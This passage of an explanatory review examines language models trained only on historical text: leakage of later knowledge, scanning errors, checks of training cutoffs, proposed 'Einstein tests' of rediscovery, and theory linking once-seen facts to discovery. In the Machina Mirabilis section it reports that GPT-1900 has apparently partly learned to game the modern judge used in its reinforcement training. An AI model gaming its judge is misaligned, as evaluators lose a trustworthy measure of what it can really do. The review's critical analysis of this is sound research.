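Evans also considers training a single model on text from all periods, with a date attached to each document, and then giving it a date in the prompt. Duderstadt and Helm (2026) point out in *A Model of the Language Process* that most language models learn from text without explicit dates, and they built TLM-1 to capture how language changes over time. A date label may be enough to get period vocabulary, but the model can't be used to test discovery, because later knowledge is still in its parameters and could affect the answer.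 Evans accepts that such a model is not truly vintage and suggests using it as a helper for one that is.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Developers have to work from scanned paper if the cutoff is before the web existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest vintage model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie's period includes general relativity but not Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

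Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove later text that had been included by mistake. It classifies each document by the short runs of words it contains. A phrase such as "Second World War" would suggest a later date.

They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing power. According to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie scored well below the twin on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions about things that did not exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

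Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. In notes published with the code on its talkie-lm account, the team also warns that the twins' training texts differ in subject matter as well as date. The comparison therefore shows the effect of changing the whole body of training text, and nobody can yet say how much of that effect is due to the date.

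The wording of the questions can also affect scores. Luo and colleagues, who built the 1913 model TypewriterLM, used a modern model to rewrite everyday scenes from a standard test in the style and setting of the period before 1800. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 3 percentage points below talkie on the original scenes that suited an earlier period. On the rewritten scenes the gap grew to 11 points, almost entirely because GPT-2 XL's score fell.

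Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but do not appear to have done so by early December. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Scanning errors

Digital publishing did not exist in 1930, so all of talkie's text had to come from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of pages into text. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, OCR turned "everything" into "everytliinff".

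Levine and colleagues measured the damage by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With equal computing power, models trained on text from ordinary OCR software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the text with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70%. These figures are averages over 63 tests. Levine and colleagues do not say exactly how they calculated efficiency, so 30% does not necessarily mean 30% as many right answers.

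Newer OCR systems built on language models make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. An invented sentence about a later event is harder to spot than a garbled word because it could pass for part of the original. The team is therefore building its own OCR system for historical documents and plans to transcribe the whole collection again.

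OCR has probably damaged scientific text more than novels. Ordinary OCR works well only on clean scans with simple layouts, and a physics paper may be full of equations and tables. A vintage model may therefore fail to rediscover a result because OCR garbled the key measurements in its training data.

Developers can also discard the worst scans. TypewriterLM's corpus comes almost entirely from books in Harvard's libraries, and Luo and colleagues kept only those with an OCR quality score above 92. That left about a fifth as many tokens as talkie had, so they made about 2.6 passes over the corpus in training.

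Scanning errors are hard to count automatically because software can mistake an old spelling for an error. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, therefore measures how often its error detector wrongly flags clean text. It also uses a hand-corrected sample to get a second estimate of the error rate.

### How later knowledge gets into old text

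Temporal leakage occurs when later information enters a corpus meant to end at an earlier date. When the team asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933. The answer listed three of his major laws but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. The model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

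Leaks of this kind can come from genuine old books. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 may have a new preface in its 1960 edition. A later editor may also have added footnotes. Libraries and websites leave traces too, such as ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Luo and colleagues removed as many of these as they could. They note that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

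Other leaks come from wrong dates. TypewriterLM gave 1918, five years after its cutoff, as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library catalogue dates a whole series to the year it started, so the filter had let in later volumes. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives were dated 1789, the year it began.

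This kind of leak is particularly bad for a test of scientific discovery, because scientific journals are also series. A journal founded in 1893 could pass a filter with a 1913 cutoff along with its volumes from the 1920s, including the papers that announced the discoveries used in the test.

Developers can reduce the risk by combining several sources of dates. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) dates books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, using information about their authors, the library's catalogue and estimates by language models. It checks the models' estimates against works with known dates.

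No filter can undo the choices of the people who preserved the text. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future" on past data, because what survives depends on what later generations cared about. If librarians took more care to preserve the papers that led to a famous discovery than papers from the same years that led nowhere, a vintage model learns from a record already biased towards the right answer. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

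### Modern judges and chat partners

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to answer questions. The standard examples for this stage are modern, so they could bring back some of what the cutoff removed. Levine and colleagues trained talkie to hold a conversation as follows:

1. They took pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing, and fine-tuned talkie on them.
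2. They had talkie answer newly generated prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging the answers, and trained it to favour the kind that the judge preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, kept the better ones and fine-tuned talkie on those.

The old books supplied period answers, but the later steps rewarded answers that a model from 2026 rated highly. After the second step, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie started answering in lists, like a modern web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and hope eventually to use vintage models as judges.

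A judge that only gives scores passes on less information than a chat partner that writes text, but it could still give higher scores to answers that agree with later science. The base model, the version before any of these steps, is safer for a test of discovery, though it is much worse at answering questions.

Other developers have kept this stage within the cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds a question-answering version of ChronoGPT whose 1999 model was fine-tuned only on text available by then. Kelly and colleagues instead took modern training examples and deleted those that mentioned later events. Luo and colleagues object to this kind of filtering because modern habits of language remain even when the facts are gone. Their own rule limits the words in an answer to those in a historical source, and it seems to do little harm to the quality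 of the answers. In a comparison judged by a modern model, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a vintage model fine-tuned on answers that modern models had written freely. However, TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters, so one might have expected it to win.

### Checking the cutoff

Every method of building a vintage model can let in information from after the cutoff, so developers also test the finished model. Some tests check for a general shift in the model's language around the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives models the opening "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and compares the probabilities of past, present and future verbs. For 13 models, the year implied by the verbs was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for an older method based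 on perplexity.

*Wieszcz-XIX* instead compares vocabulary, placing period words and words from after 1918 in matching sentences. Its largest model assigned higher probability to the period words than two modern Polish models did, and lower probability to the later words.

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, which they collected from Wikipedia's timelines. Adapting a test that the talkie team had used, they measured how surprising each model found the description of an event:

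bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter of English text, and a higher result means more surprise. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to its 1913 cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. The figures for talkie were 1.14 and 1.61. Surprise began to rise slightly before each cutoff, probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so text from before the cutoff says less about the last few years. A modern model showed no such rise over the same centuries.

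The averages show that both cutoffs are broadly real, but a few leaked documents would hardly affect an average. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 1,744 of the events, one at a time. Under their strict rule, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed rule did not require the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
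|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, trained for conversation | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These low leakage rates are hard to interpret because the models recall so little of their training data. TypewriterLM passed the relaxed test on only a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If leaked events are equally hard to recall, a leakage rate of 0.6% implies that its corpus covers about 3% of later events. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event may appear in only one document, compared with hundreds for an earlier event. It could also be lower, because a lucky guess can pass the relaxed test.

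A single round of questions can also miss a known leak. In the table, talkie has no fully correct answers about later events, but in a previous run of the same test it gave 1933 as the start of Roosevelt's New Deal.

The conversational version of talkie recalled far more earlier events than the base model. Most of the increase is probably because it had learned to answer questions, but some of the facts could have come from its conversations with Claude. Its recall of later events rose from 0.3% to 0.9%, which is only about six more events and too few to tell whether any did.

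Another problem is that a model can beat chance on a test with only two possible answers without having seen the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) asked models whether American economic growth was above or below 2% in a given quarter. It scored each model by how often the model would rank a strong quarter above a weak one, where guessing gives 0.5. A version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, presumably because its general expectations about dates happened to fit.

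Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a suspect model with models that cannot know the answers, rather than with chance. Six of the seven modern models they tested did better than versions of ChronoGPT whose training data ended before the quarter in question. The same comparison would suit vintage models. If talkie and a model whose training data ends in 1900 are equally good at guessing which of two inventions came first, talkie's score is not evidence of a leak.

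When the training text is open, researchers can search it directly. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's training text and found that its Federal Reserve documents ended on 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff.

### Could a modern model play the part?

Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1913 would be much cheaper than training one on period text, but this worked poorly in one test. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then used a separate model to estimate when each continuation had been written. The estimates peaked in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to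 1914 at a cost of about $1,440, matched the period closely.

Fine-tuning a small version of GPT-4o on period text was enough to fool the dating model, but not human readers. Given a real passage and three imitations, experts picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time. The questions covered subjects that people understood differently then, such as beri-beri, a disease many blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet.

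Newer models are much better at period style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A model might have to fill a gap in a passage, answer a factual question from the point of view of the time, or write what a particular kind of author would have said. *Chronologic* scores models both by the probability they give to the right answer compared with wrong ones and by the quality of what they write freely. The two kinds of score are not comparable.

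| Model and type of score | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base: probability | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's modern twin: probability | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Talkie, trained for conversation: free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra: free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie clearly beat its twin when scored on the probabilities it gave to answers, and it had the best overall result of the seven open models scored this way. Part of its advantage comes from style, since a model trained on the web may give a higher probability to a wrong answer that sounds modern than to a right one that sounds old. In free writing, talkie did far worse than GPT-6 Astra, even on dates. Its answers sounded about 13 years too late on average, compared with 4 years for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because more of talkie's training text comes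 from the end of the period.

GPT-6 Astra's imitations still tend towards caricature, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women. But the recent models often identify such flaws in their own answers, and *Chronologic* suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that reflect more on what they write.

That may well be right for conversation, but a model that imitates 1913 well still retains what it learned about later years. In the 2025 experiments, up to a fifth of some models' answers included remarks that something was not yet known in 1914, which only a model with later knowledge could have added.

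## Have models limited to earlier text rediscovered later science?

The best-known test for a vintage model comes from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who described it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curving of space and time by matter. Hassabis said a system that passed this test would be an artificial general intelligence, by which he means one with the full range of human cognitive abilities. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether a machine can innovate in science or only imitate the data it has accumulated.

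A cutoff of 1911 leaves a lot of Einstein's groundwork for general relativity in the training text. He published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into a single geometry in 1908. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts. The text would show a model which ideas Einstein considered promising, but the model would still have to find the equations that connect curvature to matter, which took him several more years.

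Hassabis later described a version with a cutoff of 1901, before Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity and on light. This removes the groundwork for general relativity and makes special relativity a natural target. The training text would still include some of the results and ideas behind special relativity. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that moving objects contract.

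### A protocol for the Einstein test

David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues worked out a similar idea in more detail in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and collects the knowledge that came before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but has no other outside source.
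3. The testing team explains what scientists of the time were unable to solve, without drawing attention to facts that only hindsight shows to be important.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. If it was not possible, the system can design a different one, and the experts have to get it carried out.
5. The system continues until it announces a solution, insists on a wrong one or gives up. The experts formally verify its answer and compare it with the historical breakthrough.

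The system passes if it produces something formally equivalent to the original discovery, or better. This standard is clear for special relativity, because two sets of equations either make the same predictions or they don't. It is less clear for evolution, which Benrimoh and colleagues also give as an example of a breakthrough. Charles Darwin's theory had no equations, so the experts would have to judge whether a loosely similar account was the same idea.

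The third step may be the hardest to carry out fairly. Physicists in 1900 had many unsolved problems, and a testing team that presents only the ones that led to relativity has already done part of the system's task by selecting them. The protocol also does not specify how much time the system gets or how many breakthroughs it has to reproduce. Each new target could require a different cutoff, which would mean training a new model.

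*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a looser version of the 1911 test. Testers would give the model observations from before relativity and requirements for consistency, then look for principles similar to Einstein's original insights. A model could then get credit for a good idea without working out the theory.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla has come closest to running such a test. In his Machina Mirabilis project, he trained a small vintage model, GPT-1900, and asked whether it could arrive at quantum theory or relativity. Luo and colleagues compared this same model with TypewriterLM.

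Hla pretrained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens, nearly all from before 1900. That is about 7 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for talkie. Qwen3-0.6B, a modern model with less than a fifth as many parameters, was trained on more than 1,600 times as much text.

Hla publishes his models under the account name mhla, with a short description of each. Hla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* and *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* set out how he turned the pretrained model into one that answers physics problems:

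1. He continued pretraining on physics texts.
2. He fine-tuned the model on 32,489 pairs of questions and answers, leaving out strong opinions, political positions and moral judgments that didn't fit the period.
3. He applied reinforcement learning with problems about experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics, and used a modern model to judge the answers.

The cutoff was not strict. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard pretrained model had seen some text from after 1900, and the physics texts in the sequence above run up to 1905. Those years matter for quantum theory because Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that matter emits and absorbs energy only in fixed amounts, and Einstein extended the idea to light in 1905.

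Physics texts up to 1905 could therefore have given a model half of the answer. Hla writes that a sister model, *GPT-1905*, has information about Planck's early work but none about the photon, the modern name for a particle of light. GPT-1905 has the same design as GPT-1900 and was trained on about 40 billion tokens.

Hla also made a series of models with only pre-1900 text in both pretraining and the physics stage, followed by what he calls discovery training. Success with these models would be much better evidence of rediscovery, at least for light. However, they also go through the question-and-answer stage, which uses answers written by modern models.

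### Which assumption must fail?

The physics problems describe some observations, list assumptions of classical physics and ask which of them must be wrong. One of the subjects is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. A problem on it would run along these lines:

- Observations: brighter light knocks out more electrons, but not faster ones. Light below a certain frequency knocks out none, however bright it is.
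- Assumptions: light is a continuous wave. A brighter wave delivers more energy to every part of the metal. An electron can absorb any amount of energy.
- Question: which of these assumptions must fail, and what should replace it?

Posing the problem like this helps the model a lot by giving it the relevant experiments together, telling it that they contradict classical physics and identifying the ideas that might be wrong. Philipp Lenard published the key measurements in 1902 but didn't draw Einstein's conclusion. He thought that the electrons already had their energy inside the atom and that light merely released them.

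The help is partly unavoidable, because a model with a cutoff of 1900 can't have read about an experiment from 1902, so the prompt has to include the results. But the testers could leave out the list of assumptions, or mix the decisive observations with others that turned out not to matter. GPT-1900 can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, including the problem, the reasoning and the answer, whereas Einstein's first paper on special relativity was about 30 pages long.

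### What the judge teaches

For the reinforcement learning, Hla used a method called REINFORCE, which in its simplest form changes the parameters as follows:

change in parameters ∝ reward × ∇ log p(answer)

Here p(answer) is the probability the model gave to its own answer, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that answer more likely. The judge supplies only the reward, its score for the answer, but that can be enough to teach the model some modern physics.

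Suppose the model picks one of the three assumptions above at random as the faulty one. It picks the wave theory of light in a third of its attempts, and the judge scores those attempts highest. Training makes that choice more common until the model makes it nearly every time. The model would then give the right answer without having inferred anything from the observations, even if nothing in its nineteenth-century training text supported that answer.

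A fairer test would use a phenomenon that never came up during this training, ideally one whose correct explanation doesn't involve rejecting a classical assumption. A model that had only learned to reject classical physics would get it wrong.

Hla reports a physics score of 0.58 for the sixth version of this model, and the eleventh version did best. The 0.58 is hard to interpret because the description of version 6 gives no score for a physicist or for the model before this stage. Hla also chose training step 385 because the evaluation score peaked there, and choosing the best of many noisy scores tends to make a model look slightly better than it is.

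### Two near misses

One of the model's two most interesting answers states that light consists of definite quantities of energy. The other suggests that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Both resemble ideas Einstein had in the years after the model's nominal cutoff.

The answer about light leaves out most of what made Einstein's proposal useful. He gave the size of the quantity, which is Planck's constant h times the frequency f of the light, and from this he could calculate the energy of the fastest electrons:

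maximum energy of an electron = hf − W

W is the energy needed to free an electron from the metal. The formula explains why dim light of high frequency frees electrons when bright light of low frequency doesn't. It also predicts that a graph of electron energy against frequency will be a straight line with the same slope for every metal, which Robert Millikan confirmed by 1916. None of this follows from the phrase "definite quantities of energy". The phrase could also come partly from Planck, or from Isaac Newton's much older theory that light consists of particles, which nineteenth-century books often discussed.

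The answer about gravity is perhaps more impressive, because Einstein published the idea in 1907, later than even the extra physics texts. But a prompt that describes bodies of different weight falling at the same rate, or people in a closed box who can't tell whether they are accelerating, comes close to stating the idea. The idea was also only the start of general relativity. In 1911 Einstein used it to calculate how far the Sun bends starlight and got half the value that his finished theory gave in 1915.

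The model did not get from these statements to relativity or quantum physics. Berecki calls the attempt unsuccessful in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a Croatian news summary. Hla does not claim that it succeeded. He thinks the model is probably repeating plausible words rather than reasoning its way to a conclusion, and that it has partly learned to game the judge.

That seems the most likely explanation. GPT-1900 is small and was trained on little text, and it recalled few events from before 1900 in Luo and colleagues' test. A model that recalls so little about its own period is unlikely to have reached later discoveries on its own. The near misses are still worth following up. Hla could test the same prompts on the cleaner pre-1900 series, before any training against a judge, and count how often the right idea appears among several hundred answers. If it appears just as often when the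 decisive observation is left out of the prompt, the model isn't using the evidence.

The answer about gravity might earn partial credit under the looser standard in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, but neither answer would pass under Benrimoh and colleagues' protocol.

### Writing Python with a reading list from 1930

Levine and colleagues, the talkie team, tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. This is a more modest task than making a scientific discovery. They used HumanEval, an OpenAI collection of short programming problems that a computer can mark. The prompt included several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

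They ran the test on vintage models of various sizes and a modern counterpart of each. The vintage models did far worse than their counterparts, whose training data included plenty of code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

All the correct programs by vintage models were either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model had to write the function that decodes it. If each letter has a position from 0 to 25, the two functions do this:

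encode: new position = (position + 5) mod 26

decode: new position = (position − 5) mod 26

"Mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so the count returns to "a" after "z". The model copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign to a minus. The change also works for letters near the start of the alphabet, since Python gives 23 as the remainder for −3. In some other programming languages the result would be −3, and the same change would fail.

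Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies an example with small random changes could also make the right change in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model changed the sign compared with equally small edits that make no sense here, such as turning the 5 into a 4. If it mostly changed the sign, it was probably responding to the word "decode".

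Leakage is a smaller worry here than in physics. The talkie corpus contains some text from after 1930, but a Python program would have to come from a document written at least sixty years after that cutoff. The model almost certainly learned the notation from the prompt. The examples supplied the language, and old books on algebra and ciphers covered the ideas behind the simplest problems, so the model didn't have to invent programming. The test shows that a model can pick up a little of an unfamiliar notation from a few examples, which is in-context learning under a fairly severe support shift.

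### How surprising was the future?

Levine and colleagues also looked at how well talkie anticipated events after its cutoff. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from "On This Day", a *New York Times* feature, calculated how improbable each was under talkie, in bits per byte, and averaged the results by decade. The average improbability increased after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

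The scale is logarithmic, so a small difference on it can mean a large difference in probability. In the similar test by Luo and colleagues, talkie's average was 0.47 bits per byte higher for events after its cutoff than for earlier ones. Over a description 100 letters long, that adds up to 47 bits, which means the model gives the later event's description a probability about 10¹⁴ times lower.

Much of that gap probably comes from new names and words, including new names of countries, rather than from poor foresight. A model from 1930 might give a fairly high probability to people one day reaching the Moon but would give a very low one to the name Neil Armstrong. New names and words may also explain the levelling off, because by the 1970s few of the people or institutions in the news had appeared in talkie's training text.

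Events of the 1930s and 1940s may look more predictable than they were, because many of the people involved were already well known by 1930 and some facts about those decades had leaked into talkie's training text. Either factor could help explain why the increase was greatest in the 1950s and 1960s.

Researchers could measure anticipation more directly by pairing each real event with a false one that uses the same names and vocabulary, such as a treaty that the same two countries did not sign. A model that gave the real events higher probability would have some ability to predict history, as long as no information about those events had leaked into its training data. Levine and colleagues describe their test as an early attempt and plan to study how forecasts improve with model size and get worse for events further in the future.

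### The record so far

No vintage model appears to have rediscovered a major scientific result from after its cutoff. In July 2026, *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* pointed to one attempt, Machina Mirabilis, and no later attempt seems to have appeared by early December. Nobody appears to have run Benrimoh and colleagues' full protocol either.

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie can rediscover the ideas in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind photocopiers, but they report no attempts. Turing's paper looks like the best place to start, because its mathematical argument doesn't depend on new measurements and a computer could check much of it. GPT-1905, which has a cutoff just before Einstein's paper on special relativity, would suit a test on that theory.

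Both models are very small by current standards. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest historically limited models in September 2026. A larger model would need more old text, and there may not be enough ready to use for a cutoff near 1911. Luo and colleagues' collection of pre-1914 text is only about a fifth the size of talkie's.

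## Which training data make the discovery of unseen facts more likely?

The vintage models built so far may be too small to rediscover much, but the make-up of their training text could matter as well as its amount. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model is more likely to produce true statements it has never seen if its training data contain many monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once.

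### Counting what appears once

The argument starts from an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 moths, and six of them are the only members of their species in the catch, the Good–Turing estimate is that the next moth has a 6% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. Each of those six would have been new to someone who had caught only the other 99, so a moth picked at random from the catch has a 6% chance of being one that would have been new.

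If the training data are a random sample of what their sources contain, the share of the data made up of facts that appear only once ("monofacts") estimates the probability that the next fact from those sources will be new (the "missing mass").

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to show why models make false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can supply. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often those statements occur. A calibrated model must therefore leave some probability for facts it hasn't seen. Because it can't tell which unseen statements are true, it spreads this probability over a vast number of them, nearly all false. Leaving out some terms that are usually small,

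rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − calibration error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid this by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor predictor of text.

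Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the monofact rate to test how it affects the rate of false statements. They trained very simple models, which learn only what tends to follow each item in a list, on facts about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% of the output. They also fine-tuned a small language model on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40% without changing the monofact rate. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about some facts, so that it less often stated ones it was unsure of. They left open whether repetition also makes a model worse at learning general rules.

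### The frontier

Kalai and Vempala assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since false statements far outnumber true ones, a model would hardly ever discover a true one under this assumption. Under similar assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that a model giving any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly give some to false ones.

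Treating all unseen statements as equally likely makes sense for birthdays but not for chemistry. Someone who knows that table salt is NaCl but has never seen a compound of potassium and bromine should think KBr much more likely than K₇Br.

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. Given the training data, each frontier statement has a probability of being true between α and β. Beyond the frontier, almost everything is false. A true frontier statement is a discovery and a false one is a hallucination, so a model that explores the frontier should expect both:

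α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected false statements on the frontier ≤ β / (1 − β)

If β is 0.2, the upper limit is 0.25, so there are at least four false statements for every discovery. That could still be worthwhile in a field where checking a candidate takes little time or money.

### A ceiling on discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues then derive a limit on how often a model can make discoveries:

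1. On average, at most a fraction β of the probability that the model gives to the frontier can go to true statements.
2. The probability it gives to the frontier can exceed the missing mass by no more than its calibration error, C.
3. The missing mass is unlikely to be much larger than the monofact rate, M. With N training examples and a chance δ of being wrong, the excess is at most √(3 ln(3/δ) / N).

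Together, these steps give

expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × (M + C + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.3, the calibration error is 0.05 and frontier statements have at most a 0.2 chance of being true. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.035, so the ceiling is 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.035), or about 7.7%. Doubling the monofact rate to 0.6 would raise the ceiling to 13.7%.

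The second step also assumes that when the calculation groups statements by the probability the model gives them, no group contains both frontier statements and statements from the training data. This is a strong assumption for a model that generalises well, because such a model may give a plausible new formula about the same probability as one in its training data.

A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee more discoveries, since a model could stay far below it. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore also derive a floor, which is roughly

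α × (1 − ρ) × (M − C)

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall beyond the frontier. If the model can't tell plausible statements from arbitrary ones, ρ is close to 1 and the floor is close to zero. Calibration error raises the ceiling but lowers the floor. Uzunoglu and colleagues say that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so the formulas are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

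### Formulas and DNA edits

To test the prediction, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on two tasks.

In the materials task, the prompt lists a material's elements, some properties such as its stability, and the positions of the atoms in its crystal, but not which element is at each position. The model has to give the formula. One training example lists boron, cerium and magnesium and eight atomic positions, and the answer is CeMg₆B. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after the models' knowledge cutoffs in June and August 2024.

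In the genomics task, the prompt gives a stretch of DNA 200 letters long and the desired changes in its activity in three types of human cell. The model has to name the single edit that produces those changes. The measurements came from *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* (Gosai, Castro and colleagues, October 2024). The test examples were held out at random from the same data.

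The definition of a monofact differed between tasks. A material counted as a monofact if no other training example had the same set of elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide would count as repeats even though their formulas differ. A DNA sequence counted as one if no other training example shared more than 150 letters with it.

For each task, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The models first trained on 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA sequences with answers only. They then trained on 4,000 examples with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which was given the right answer. The models made one pass over the data in each stage.

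The share of exactly correct answers rose with the monofact rate in both tasks. This held for both models, after both stages, and with either one attempt or 16. The table shows pass@16 for gpt-oss-20b on new materials after the second stage.

| Prompt | No monofacts | Half monofacts | All monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without atom positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

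Most of the improvement came in the upper half of the range. With atom positions, raising the share of monofacts from zero to half added 1.2 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference.

The atom positions greatly narrow down the possible formulas. There are only 21 ways to divide eight atoms among three elements, so 16 blind guesses would include the right formula more than half the time. Another example, with 36 atoms and five elements, has over 52,000 possible divisions. However, the gain from monofacts was almost the same without the positions, so they do not explain it.

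The measured success rate rose by less than a third, which is modest compared with what the formula allows. With the other values from the worked example, raising the monofact rate from 0 to 1 would raise the ceiling almost thirteenfold, from 1.7% to 21.7%. The success rate and the ceiling are not directly comparable, because the ceiling applies to single statements without a prompt, but the experiment suggests that the monofact rate is one of several influences.

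### Facts seen once, or more variety?

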